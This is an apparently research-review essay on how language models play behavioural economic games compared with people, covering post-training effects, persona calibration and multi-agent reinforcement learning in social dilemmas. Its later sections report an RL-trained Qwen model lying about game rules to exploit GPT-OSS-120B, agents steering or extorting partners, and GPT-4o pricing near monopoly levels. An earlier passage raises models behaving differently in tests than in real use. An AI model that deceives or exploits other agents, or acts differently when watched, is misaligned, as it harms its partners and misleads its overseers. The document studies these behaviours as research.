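In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four Llama models each play the game in 1,000 separate sessions. All eight models' requests differed significantly from people's. The more advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20, and GPT-4 requested 19 every time. GPT-3.5's requests instead varied more than people's and averaged 15.5.

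The human results were almost useless for predicting GPT-4's request of 19. They give that request a probability of 12 percent, compared with 10 percent from picking one of the ten numbers at random. Against GPT-4, a player who relied on them would request 17 and receive 17 shekels, while one who had tested the model would request 18 and receive 38.

It isn't clear what produced the 19s. They fit a level-1 player, but 19 is also the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, earning 21 on average. A naive reinforcement learner among random players would therefore also learn to request 19. As the other players learned to do the same, it would move down to 18, whereas GPT-4 started each session afresh and had no earlier play to learn from.

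Gao and colleagues also tried two variants. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other requests 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so going lower than 19 doesn't reduce the base payment. The share of people choosing 19 rose from 12 percent in the original game to 47 percent in the cycle version and 40 percent in the costless one. GPT-4 requested 19 in both, as it had in the original game, so it looked more human only because people's choices had changed. This fits a hypothesis in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models respond to a game's general category but not to its particular structure.

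The figures that Manning and Horton reproduce show that people's choices shifted greatly towards 19 in the costless version. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet also shifted to 19. Gao and colleagues treat this change as a failure of the models because they describe people's choices as not significantly different between the versions. On this point the models followed people better than Gao and colleagues say.

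### Changing the words and showing examples

GPT-4 almost always requested 20 instead of 19 when the same rules were written in Chinese. GPT-3.5's average request rose from 15.5 in English to 17.5 in Chinese and 18.1 in German. A test in one language may therefore not predict how an agent will behave in another.

Other changes to the prompt had little effect on GPT-4. It still requested 19 when Gao and colleagues told it that it was a human player or a rational player, asked it to think step by step, or said that the task mattered to their career. GPT-3.5 averaged about 15.3 in either role, but its answers varied much less than before. Given the same prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet requested 20 almost every time in April 2024 and 19 almost every time in October.

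The researchers then tried to make the models' answers vary as much as people's do. They collected answers from 143 Americans and gave the models those people's age, education, religion and other details. The models' answers became neither more varied nor more human. Apparently, the models could infer little from these details about how far ahead a person thinks.

Examples had a stronger effect. GPT-3.5 averaged 17.8 after seeing worked answers of 18, 19 and 20, and 14 after seeing answers of 11, 12 and 13. Gao and colleagues compare this to the demand effect in human experiments, where participants work out what the experimenter wants and do it. If models do this, they might cooperate in a test but behave differently in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

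However, a model that only continues patterns would also copy the examples, even without recognising that it was in an experiment. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by labelling the examples as mistakes. A model that continues patterns would still shift its answers towards the examples, while one that supplies what the experimenter wants would avoid them.

Giving GPT-4 the original paper brought its answers closer to people's, but they still differed significantly. Only a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on the 108 students' choices, with reasons reconstructed from the paper, passed their statistical test. Because it was trained on those choices, its success is little evidence of how it would play a new game. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on a large body of human decisions, also failed the test.

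### Remembering a famous game

Gao and colleagues chose this game partly because it is little known. To check whether the models knew it, they asked each one 100 times to state the rules. No model got them right more than 2.9 percent of the time. For the much more famous beauty contest game, the models were right 75 to 100 percent of the time.

In the beauty contest, players typically guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player guesses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22, and the equilibrium is 0. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) reports that people guessed 35.6 on average, a little under one step of reasoning, while GPT-4o guessed 11.2, almost four steps. But when Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the 11-20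 game 1,000 times, it requested 19, a single step, in 87 percent of runs.

Memory could explain why the same model seems to think further ahead than people in the beauty contest but less far in the 11-20 game. A model that has read that the answer to the beauty contest is 0 will guess low without reasoning through the steps. But the payoffs also differ, since each further step in the 11-20 game gives up a guaranteed shekel, while a lower guess in the beauty contest gives up no guaranteed money. A model that can't recite the rules may still have read the results.

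Experiments that alter familiar games provide more direct evidence. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites one study in which models kept playing the standard strategy after researchers changed the payoffs and moved the equilibrium. In another, models performed far worse on randomly generated games than on well-known ones. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a match with human data in a famous game until the match also holds when the payoffs change.

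### Newer models can count the steps

The models in Gao's study date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on an altered version of the game with requests from 50 to 70. Undercutting the other player by two earned a bonus of 24, and undercutting by one earned 8. A player at each level therefore requests two less than a player one level below, from 70 at level 0 to 50 at level 10.

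When the prompt described how sophisticated the opponent was, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma gave the correct reply in 88 to 91 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49 percent, but its reply was within one level of the correct one in 99 percent. Its individual steps were sound, and it usually stopped one step early. People rarely reason beyond about four levels, so these models can calculate much further than people do.

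The models also did well when they saw 30 of the opponent's past requests instead of a description. If those requests were consistent enough to reveal the opponent's level, accuracy ranged from 80.5 to 90.5 percent. Most errors occurred against opponents who requested 52. The models usually identified these opponents correctly, but in 64 of 80 trials they requested 70, when requesting 50 would have earned 74 with the bonus. In a game where players divide a fixed amount, the models chose the correct reply less than 3 percent of the time when given the same kind of evidence.

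Zhang and Sarkar tested what the models can do when they know something about the opponent, not what they choose against a stranger. If a newer model still requests 19 against a stranger, it can probably work out 18 or 17 but may expect the stranger to request 20. In that case, a forecaster would need to know the model's beliefs about other players as well as its skill.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing free play in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They compared GPT-5-mini's requests with people's in 884 variants of the game. GPT-5-mini scored 12.2 on a scale where 0 means no closer to people than random choices and 100 means as close as another sample of people would be. The distance measure is symmetric, so people's choices are nearly as far from GPT-5-mini's as random choices are from people's. GPT-5-mini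 also scored −1.0 on group earnings in public goods games and 40.5 on gains from trade in a bargaining game, so the failure isn't limited to guessing what a stranger will request.

### Agents built to think like people

Manning and Horton accept that unmodified models are poor substitutes for people, but argue that researchers can build better substitutes. They wrote ten descriptions of a player, most of them based on level-k theory, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They calculated which mixture of these players, all built on GPT-4o, best matched the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students. Players who varied between levels 1 and 3 made up 47 percent of the mixture, and those who varied between levels 0 and 5 made up 34 percent.

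Matching people's choices in the original game proves little, because a mixture of players told to always pick a certain number can match them perfectly. Manning and Horton therefore tested their mixtures on the cycle and costless versions of the game. The level-k players came much closer to people's choices than unmodified GPT-4o did, while the fixed-number players did worse than GPT-4o. A mixture of historical figures, 89 percent of it Julius Caesar, also failed this test.

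In their largest test, they defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range, the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some games both players can win the bonus together, and in others only one can. They drew 1,500 games at random and registered their predictions before collecting any human choices. After exclusions, 4,249 people had played 1,490 of the games, about three people per game. Because they drew the games at random, they can generalize the average result to the whole family.

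On average, the level-k players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as unmodified GPT-4o did. For example, if GPT-4o gave one of those choices a 10 percent chance, the level-k players would typically give it about 15 percent. The ratio was 1.38 when they were compared with Nash equilibrium and 1.48 when they were compared with a standard model of human reasoning, although Manning and Horton added that last comparison after registering their plan.

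The level-k players gave people's choices only 1.22 times the probability that a uniform guess did. The two ratios imply that a uniform guess predicted people about a quarter better than unmodified GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's narrow range of answers probably explains much of this. Manning and Horton assumed that every player chooses at random a fifth of the time, so if GPT-4o always picks the same number out of ten, every other number gets a probability of 2 percent, compared with 10 percent under a uniform guess.

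Calibration also showed that people's choices in one game don't always predict how others will play a variant of it. New participants who played a version with numbers from 1 to 10 most often chose 8, whereas the students' results would have suggested 7. In two of the four new games in that experiment, the level-k players predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices did.

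These results support using language models to predict human behavior if researchers first calibrate the models on related human data, but they don't support using human behavior to predict what unmodified agents will do. The level-k players behave more like people because Manning and Horton told them how far to think ahead.

Na and colleagues found that even the calibrated forecasts have limits. They used the same family of games and gave GPT-5-mini short profiles based on individual people's choices. One profile listed a choice of 6 from a range of 1 to 6 and a sensitivity to payoffs of 9 out of 10. With profiles of this one trait, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 12.2 to 73.5.

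That score pools many games with the same type of bonus. When Na and colleagues compared requests game by game, GPT-5-mini did better without the profiles. The profiles had improved predictions of the overall mix of requests, but not of how people respond to a particular change in payoffs. Manning and Horton found an improvement game by game, but they used an older model, different instructions and a different measure, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. The profiles also transferred badly to public goods games, where Na and colleagues found that using them lowered the score from −1.0 to −68.0.

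### Describing how the strategies differ

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes a general theory of why models play differently from people. People try to work out the classical solution to a game, but they have limited time and memory, so they deviate from it in systematic ways. A model avoids these errors in a famous game because it retrieves the solution from its training text. In an unfamiliar game it also makes errors, but in a different pattern from people's.

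The theory fits the contrast between the beauty contest and the 11-20 game. It also implies that models should give nothing in the dictator game and defect in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, since those are the textbook solutions and both games are at least as famous as the beauty contest. But in one earlier study that Teo surveys, GPT-3.5 gave more than people did in the dictator game and cooperated 65 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people.

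In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) started from data instead of a theory. They used existing records of 411 people playing 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple bots, each with a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and an open OpenAI model then played the same bots under similar instructions. AlphaEvolve, a search system, wrote and revised short programs to predict each player's next move, favouring programs that were accurate and easy to read.

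The strongest models won more often than people and beat more complicated opponents. The simple programs that best predicted the choices of people and of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same two parts. One kept a running score for each move, as a reinforcement learner does, and the other tracked what the opponent tended to do. Gemini's program tracked the opponent in more detail and also used what other moves would have earned to update its scores. These programs may not describe how people or Gemini choose.

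Both programs describe a player with a separate model of its opponent, which a naive learner lacks. In this game, people therefore seem to be the better guide to the kind of strategy Gemini uses, but a forecaster who relied on them would underestimate how well Gemini exploits a predictable opponent.

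## The same models before and after post-training

GPT-4o played differently from humans in the 11-20 game, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro in rock-paper-scissors, but neither result shows which part of the model's training caused the difference. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version comes closer to isolating the cause, because the two share an architecture and pretraining text. Outside researchers can make this comparison only if the developer releases both versions, so the evidence comes from open-weight models.

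The case for human experiments assumes that a model's social behaviour still comes mainly from human text after its developer has turned it into an assistant, and this comparison tests that assumption.

### Predicting people and playing like them

Researchers measure human likeness in two ways. In the first, they show the model a transcript of a real person's game, cut off just before one of the person's choices, and record the probability p the model gives to that choice. The usual score is −log p, averaged over many choices, so lower is better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30. In the second method, they let the model play and compare its choices with people's.

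A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap halfway through. Suppose a person switches options once, a few trials after the swap. A rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be wrong only on that trial. But if the same rule is used to generate choices, it may never switch from its first option.

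Play matters more than prediction for forecasting how agents will behave, because a deployed agent responds to a history that it helped to create. Most large comparisons still use prediction because researchers can apply it to existing human data.

A post-trained agent can describe how people behave without behaving that way itself. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their post-trained versions 59 survey questions about economic opinions. The base versions came closer to the real distribution of answers when the models answered as individual respondents, but the post-trained versions generally did better when asked to estimate the percentages directly. The post-trained version of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model put 43 percent of answers in the wrong category as a respondent and 19 percent as an estimator, compared with 27 and 22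 percent for its base version. The base models weren't very close as respondents either, since assuming that all four answers were equally common would also have misplaced 27 percent.

### Games with a history

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, people accepted or rejected proposed splits of a sum that lost value over time. In the persuasion game, they decided whether to buy from a seller who could lie about quality, and in the negotiation game they haggled over a price. Other participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a coordination game in which each player prefers a different option. Their opponents were all language models or strategies taken from one, though nobody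 told the participants this beforehand.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to an option, such as accepting, with what the person did. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. They excluded pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3, or in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

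| Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in multi-round games. They still won by about five to one when both versions received prompts in the same format, so the format doesn't explain the result. Post-trained models won in one-round games and lotteries.

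The same reversal appeared within single games. Post-trained models predicted the first round of bargaining better, by 61 wins to 32, but the base models did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Differences between datasets can't explain this reversal, because it occurs partway through the same game.

The number of wins does not show how much the size of the advantage varied between games, however. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game. The advantage was therefore smallest in the games most like those researchers have used to study cooperation among language agents.

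### Approved conduct and actual conduct

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to what post-training rewards. Human raters favour answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but people in long games also bluff and retaliate. A model that learns from the raters will therefore predict what people approve of instead of what they do. The resulting error is small for a single decision, where people stay fairly close to the norm, but larger once two players have a history.

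The mathematics of preference training shows how this could happen. The usual method raises the reward while penalizing distance from the starting model, and its ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose people retaliate after 60 percent of betrayals and forgive 40 percent, and the base model does the same. If raters' approval makes the reward for forgiving 2 points higher and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by about 7.4. The trained model then forgives 83 percent of the time.

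Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* to show that if a model already matches people, any reward that prefers some of their answers to others will make it less like them. If the model starts out different from people, preference training can make it match them only if the reward happens to correct exactly that difference.

They also trained models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Compared with weighting all answers equally, giving extra weight to popular answers lowered the probability the models gave to new human answers. So did giving extra weight to unpopular answers or assigning the weights at random. Models can therefore lose some human likeness even when raters don't favour any particular kind of conduct.

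Uneven weighting doesn't easily explain why post-trained models did better in one-round games, though. *SimBench* (2025) suggests that the effect of post-training may depend on how much people agree, since instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people disagree. Another possibility is that base models are better at extending a pattern. From the second round on, the transcript contains the person's earlier choices, and a model trained only to continue text may be good at picking up that person's habits. In that case, the base model would succeed for much the same reason as the rule that predicts people will repeat themselves, and its success wouldn't show that it plays like a person.

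Shapira and colleagues also use "normative" for two standards that can conflict. They describe approved conduct as fair and cooperative, but they also cite how closely models match Nash equilibrium in one-round games, where the average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, fairness recommends cooperation and the equilibrium is defection. Their account correctly predicts that post-trained models will forecast people better in one-round games, but it leaves open whether post-training makes a model more or less cooperative. GPT-4o showed both tendencies when it gave away half its money as a dictator and accepted $1 out of $100 as a responder.

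### Small differences across many experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader comparison. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The experiments include public goods games and repeated two-player games, but also tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is an English word.

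They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model was worse than a random score from the base model about 54 percent of the time.

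However, the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have become better at predicting people. This trend comes from a single developer, but it suggests that studies of older models may understate the effect of current post-training.

Part of the loss could come from overconfidence. Suppose 70 percent of people cooperate in some situation. A model that gives cooperation a probability of 70 percent scores 0.61 on average, and one that gives it 99 percent scores 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Both models identify the more common choice. Binz and colleagues also counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

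The same example shows why a poor score can exaggerate the problem for forecasters. The overconfident model would nearly always cooperate if it played the game, and human data would also have made cooperation the best guess. A loss of variety in a model's answers does more damage when someone uses many copies of the model to imitate a crowd. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured this loss in Qwen3-14B by collecting ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouping similar ones. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the post-trained model's answers fell into 3.6.

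Binz and colleagues also tested whether personal details improve predictions by starting each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, nationality, education and other known facts. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and post-trained models. Personas can make a group of simulated answers look more human, as they did for responders in the ultimatum game, but these details barely helped to predict individual participants' choices.

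### Centaur

Further training can also make a model more like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices from the 160 experiments in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. They trained the model only to predict participants' responses, and adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the originals. For new participants in the same experiments, the average score improved from 0.58 to 0.44, which corresponds to raising the typical probability given to a person's actual choice from about 56 to 64 percent.

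Centaur also predicted people better in Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, with an average effect of 0.28. This gain is twice as large as the average loss from reasoning training, so post-training doesn't have to reduce human likeness. Its effect depends on whether the developer trains the model to match people's responses or to give answers that people prefer.

The evidence that Centaur behaves like people is weaker when it makes its own choices. In the task where the better option changes, Centaur predicted choices better than the ordinary Llama model. But when Namazova and colleagues let it choose for itself, it adapted less than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. In a task that measures exploration, Centaur's developers found that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore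 more when it had more choices left. Centaur also failed to reproduce human requests in the 11-20 game.

### How much of the past a model can see

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined play instead of prediction in seven model lineages, each consisting of a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The prompt stated a 99 percent chance of another round and told the models to aim for long-run points.

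The first row of the table averages the six games with a clear cooperative action. The other rows show cooperation when 40 rounds were visible.

| | Base | Trained on examples | Then on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds | −1 point | −8 points | −11 points |
| Public goods game, 0.8 returned per token | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Public goods game, 0.4 returned per token | 57% | 34% | 31% |
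| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |

Seeing more of the past lowered cooperation in every post-trained version, and the drop was larger than in the base model in six of the seven lineages. About 70 percent of the average difference was already present after training on examples, when the model imitates answers and receives no rewards. The change is therefore poor evidence that post-training turned these models into something like the reinforcement learners in Gathering.

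The base models' averages are misleading. In the public goods game, three of the seven contributed more than 98 percent of the time, whatever the return, and a fourth contributed about 48 percent of the time, close to chance, at every return. People's cooperation depends on what it costs and on what others do. A model that ignores both may cooperate just as often after a longer history simply because it doesn't respond to the game. Two of the other base models cooperated less when they saw more rounds, by 6 and 8 percentage points.

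An experiment with people offers a partial comparison. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Partners changed at random and stayed anonymous, so the experimenters could control each player's memory of a partner by showing, before each choice, what the two had done in their last zero to four meetings. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent when players saw no past meetings, peaked at about 60 percent when they saw two, and was significantly lower when they saw four.

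Ma and colleagues explain the peak with a formula for conditional cooperators, in which the chance of cooperating is

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L).

L is the number of rounds shown, and n is the number of those rounds in which the partner cooperated. The fitted values are α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30. If the partner always cooperated, the chance of cooperating rises from 91 percent with two rounds shown to 99 percent with four, because people are less likely to defect after a longer record of cooperation. If the partner cooperated only half the time, the chance falls from 80 to 76 percent, because past defections have more influence. A longer memory therefore makes established cooperation more stable but harder to restore after defections.

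The post-trained models look more human than the base models on this point, since their cooperation also falls when they see more than two rounds. The prediction studies would suggest the opposite. But the human experiment stopped at four rounds and the models saw 40, so it isn't known whether people's cooperation would keep falling.

The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, replaced the visible history with an equally long invented record of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. Removing the instruction to reason step by step often reduced the decline in cooperation, which fits the finding that reasoning models are more inclined to free-ride.

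Liu and colleagues also gave each version fixed records and asked for a single choice. In the public goods game, contributions averaged about 73 percent whether the prompt announced the final round or a 99 percent chance of another, although a rational player would have contributed nothing in a final round.

### Forecasting the models that companies deploy

Base models best predict how people play long games, but businesses use assistants that have been post-trained. Developers don't release the base versions of their most advanced models, so outsiders can't measure how far post-training has moved those models from human behaviour. Post-training also differs between companies, which may be one reason for the large differences between developers that Affonso found.

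How much less a forecaster should rely on human data depends on the measure. The loss is small in Psych-201 and modest in Shapira's repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game, while cooperation in COOPSHIFT's prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 points. These studies used different models and games, but feedback between players could also turn a small difference in each decision into a large one over many rounds. For example, suppose two agents start a feud in 1 percent of cooperative rounds and end it in 10 percent of feuding rounds. In the long run, they cooperate about 91 percent of the time. If post-training lowers the chance of ending a feud to 2 percent, they cooperate about 67 percent of the time.

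None of these studies compared the models with reinforcement learners, so the results lower confidence in human economic experiments as a guide without raising confidence in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

They also suggest that human experiments are probably a better guide to how two agents will treat each other when they first meet than to how they will behave after 40 rounds. Post-trained models predicted people best in one-round games and in the opening rounds of longer ones. Similarly, most of the small models that Bin Tareaf tested in the public goods game contributed about as much as people at the start, but none did at the end.

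## Training language models on social dilemmas with reinforcement learning

Most post-training rewards a model for answers that raters prefer or that pass a test, not for points scored in a game with another player. A developer could instead reward language models for their scores in a social dilemma, as researchers have done with small networks. The models' human habits might then lead them to cooperation that networks starting from random play rarely find, or the reward might erase those habits. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this on three games of ten rounds each in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

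### The three games

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the actions A and B so that a model could not simply reproduce its training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. Each player proposes how many of each item to keep. If the proposals add up to more than the supply, the players receive shares in proportion to what they asked for.

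Trust-and-Split applies the same rule to ten coins but adds private information and messages. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends a message and makes a proposal, and the hands are then revealed.

If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100 points. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. The player with the losing hand therefore gains 5 points by being greedy, while the partner loses 50. Each player has the winning hand half the time on average, so two honest players who ask for nothing when they have the losing hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two greedy players.

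### How multi-agent GRPO works

The developers of DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. Piche and colleagues extended it to games:

1. The model plays complete games against a copy of itself. Several games share a random seed, so the players face the same hands or item values in each.
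2. For each turn, a program adds up the points the player earns from then on, giving later rounds less weight. This total is the return, G.
3. The program subtracts the average return at the same turn in the other games of the group. The difference is the advantage, A.
4. Training makes the text the player wrote in that turn more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.
5. The updated model plays new games, and the process repeats.

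For game k in a group of K games, the advantage is

A_k = G_k − (sum of the other games' returns) / (K − 1).

If three games produce returns of 20, 26 and 32, the advantage in the last one is 32 − 23 = 9, where 23 is the mean of the other two returns. A language model trained this way is a naive learner like the networks in Gathering, but it starts with what it learned from text.

### Greedy play, and where it started

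Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and all of them converged to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above 1 point a round, the score for mutual defection, then gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and became greedy without first doing better. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

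The prisoner's dilemma scores are weak evidence that the models had the cooperative habits Piche and colleagues say they lost. Two players who choose at random each average 2.25 points a round, so a score above 1 doesn't require any inclination to cooperate. Relabelling the actions may also have removed much of the inclination the models had. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperate nearly all the time when the actions are called Cooperate and Defect. Renaming them Circle and Square produced noisy, mixed play in all four models tested. Training with the original labels would better test whether reward can overcome a strong habit.

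The result still favours multi-agent reinforcement learning as a guide to models trained this way. The Split No-Comm instructions mention multiple rounds but not how many, so game theory allows both cooperative and greedy equilibria. Experiments with small naive learners more specifically predicted greed, and that prediction was correct.

### Exploiting a larger model

The same training can teach a model to exploit a partner that doesn't learn. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between them kept growing.

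Qwen's method included lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims without checking them and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead. GPT-5 nano also accepted the false claims, although Qwen needed about 150 steps to start exploiting it and the researchers could afford only one run.

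Human experiments would be a poor guide to this pair. People lie in bargaining, but it is hard to imagine volunteers accepting round after round that scissors beat rock. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports a related result with partners that do learn. The trained agents steered other learning language models towards outcomes that favoured the steering agent in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and towards outcomes that were good for both in other games.

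### Advantage Alignment

LOLA, the designed remedy for naive learning, requires too much computation for a large language model. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces agent 1's advantage at turn t with

A¹_t + βγ A²_t Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k.

A¹_t and A²_t are how much better than usual the turn was for agents 1 and 2, respectively. The sum records how well agent 1 has done in earlier turns, with recent turns counting most. The discount γ is a little below 1, and β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the formula reduces to multi-agent GRPO.

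Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and agent 1 can take an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and +3 for its partner. If agent 1's only earlier turn had an advantage of +2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so training encourages the action. If the earlier turn had an advantage of −2, the total is −3.43, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help its partner when its own earlier turns have gone well and to stop when they have gone badly, which is close to tit-for-tat.

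In half of the training games on average, Piche and colleagues also paired the agent with a saved earlier version of itself. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators are models trained on the sum of both players' points.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
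| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy players, but they exploited unconditional cooperators. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent with ordinary multi-agent GRPO against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned a higher reward.

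The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended with constantly greedy play, and all three attempts with an Olmo model ended in malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages, which a company would not normally have for a competitor's agent.

### The partners a learner meets

Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to cooperation even when the reward has no term for the partner's interests. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The models chose each move from the full history of the game. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind of partner it faced. These models converged to cooperation, but models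 trained only against another learner converged to defection, as did models that were told who their partner was.

In Weis and colleagues' explanation, training with varied partners teaches a model to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This makes the model open to extortion, in which a partner rewards and punishes it so that it cooperates more while the partner keeps the larger share. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training reinforces that cooperation.

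Language models already adapt to a transcript, so training them against varied partners might be enough to prevent greed. Piche and colleagues found that training an agent against a store of its earlier versions did not prevent greed without the Advantage Alignment term, but those versions are probably much more alike than random strategies. Until someone trains language models against a varied group, the forecast of greed applies most clearly to models trained against copies of themselves.

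### Training on choices and lessons

A developer can also change how a model plays without having it play against anyone. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best choices under each of two utility functions in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on small sets of these choices and the reasoning behind them. One function counts only the player's own payoff. The other also counts what the player would get if everyone acted the same way, a version of Kant's moral rule.

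The models then set prices in a market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to the monopoly level. The self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, the moral version charged well below it, and the original charged slightly above it.

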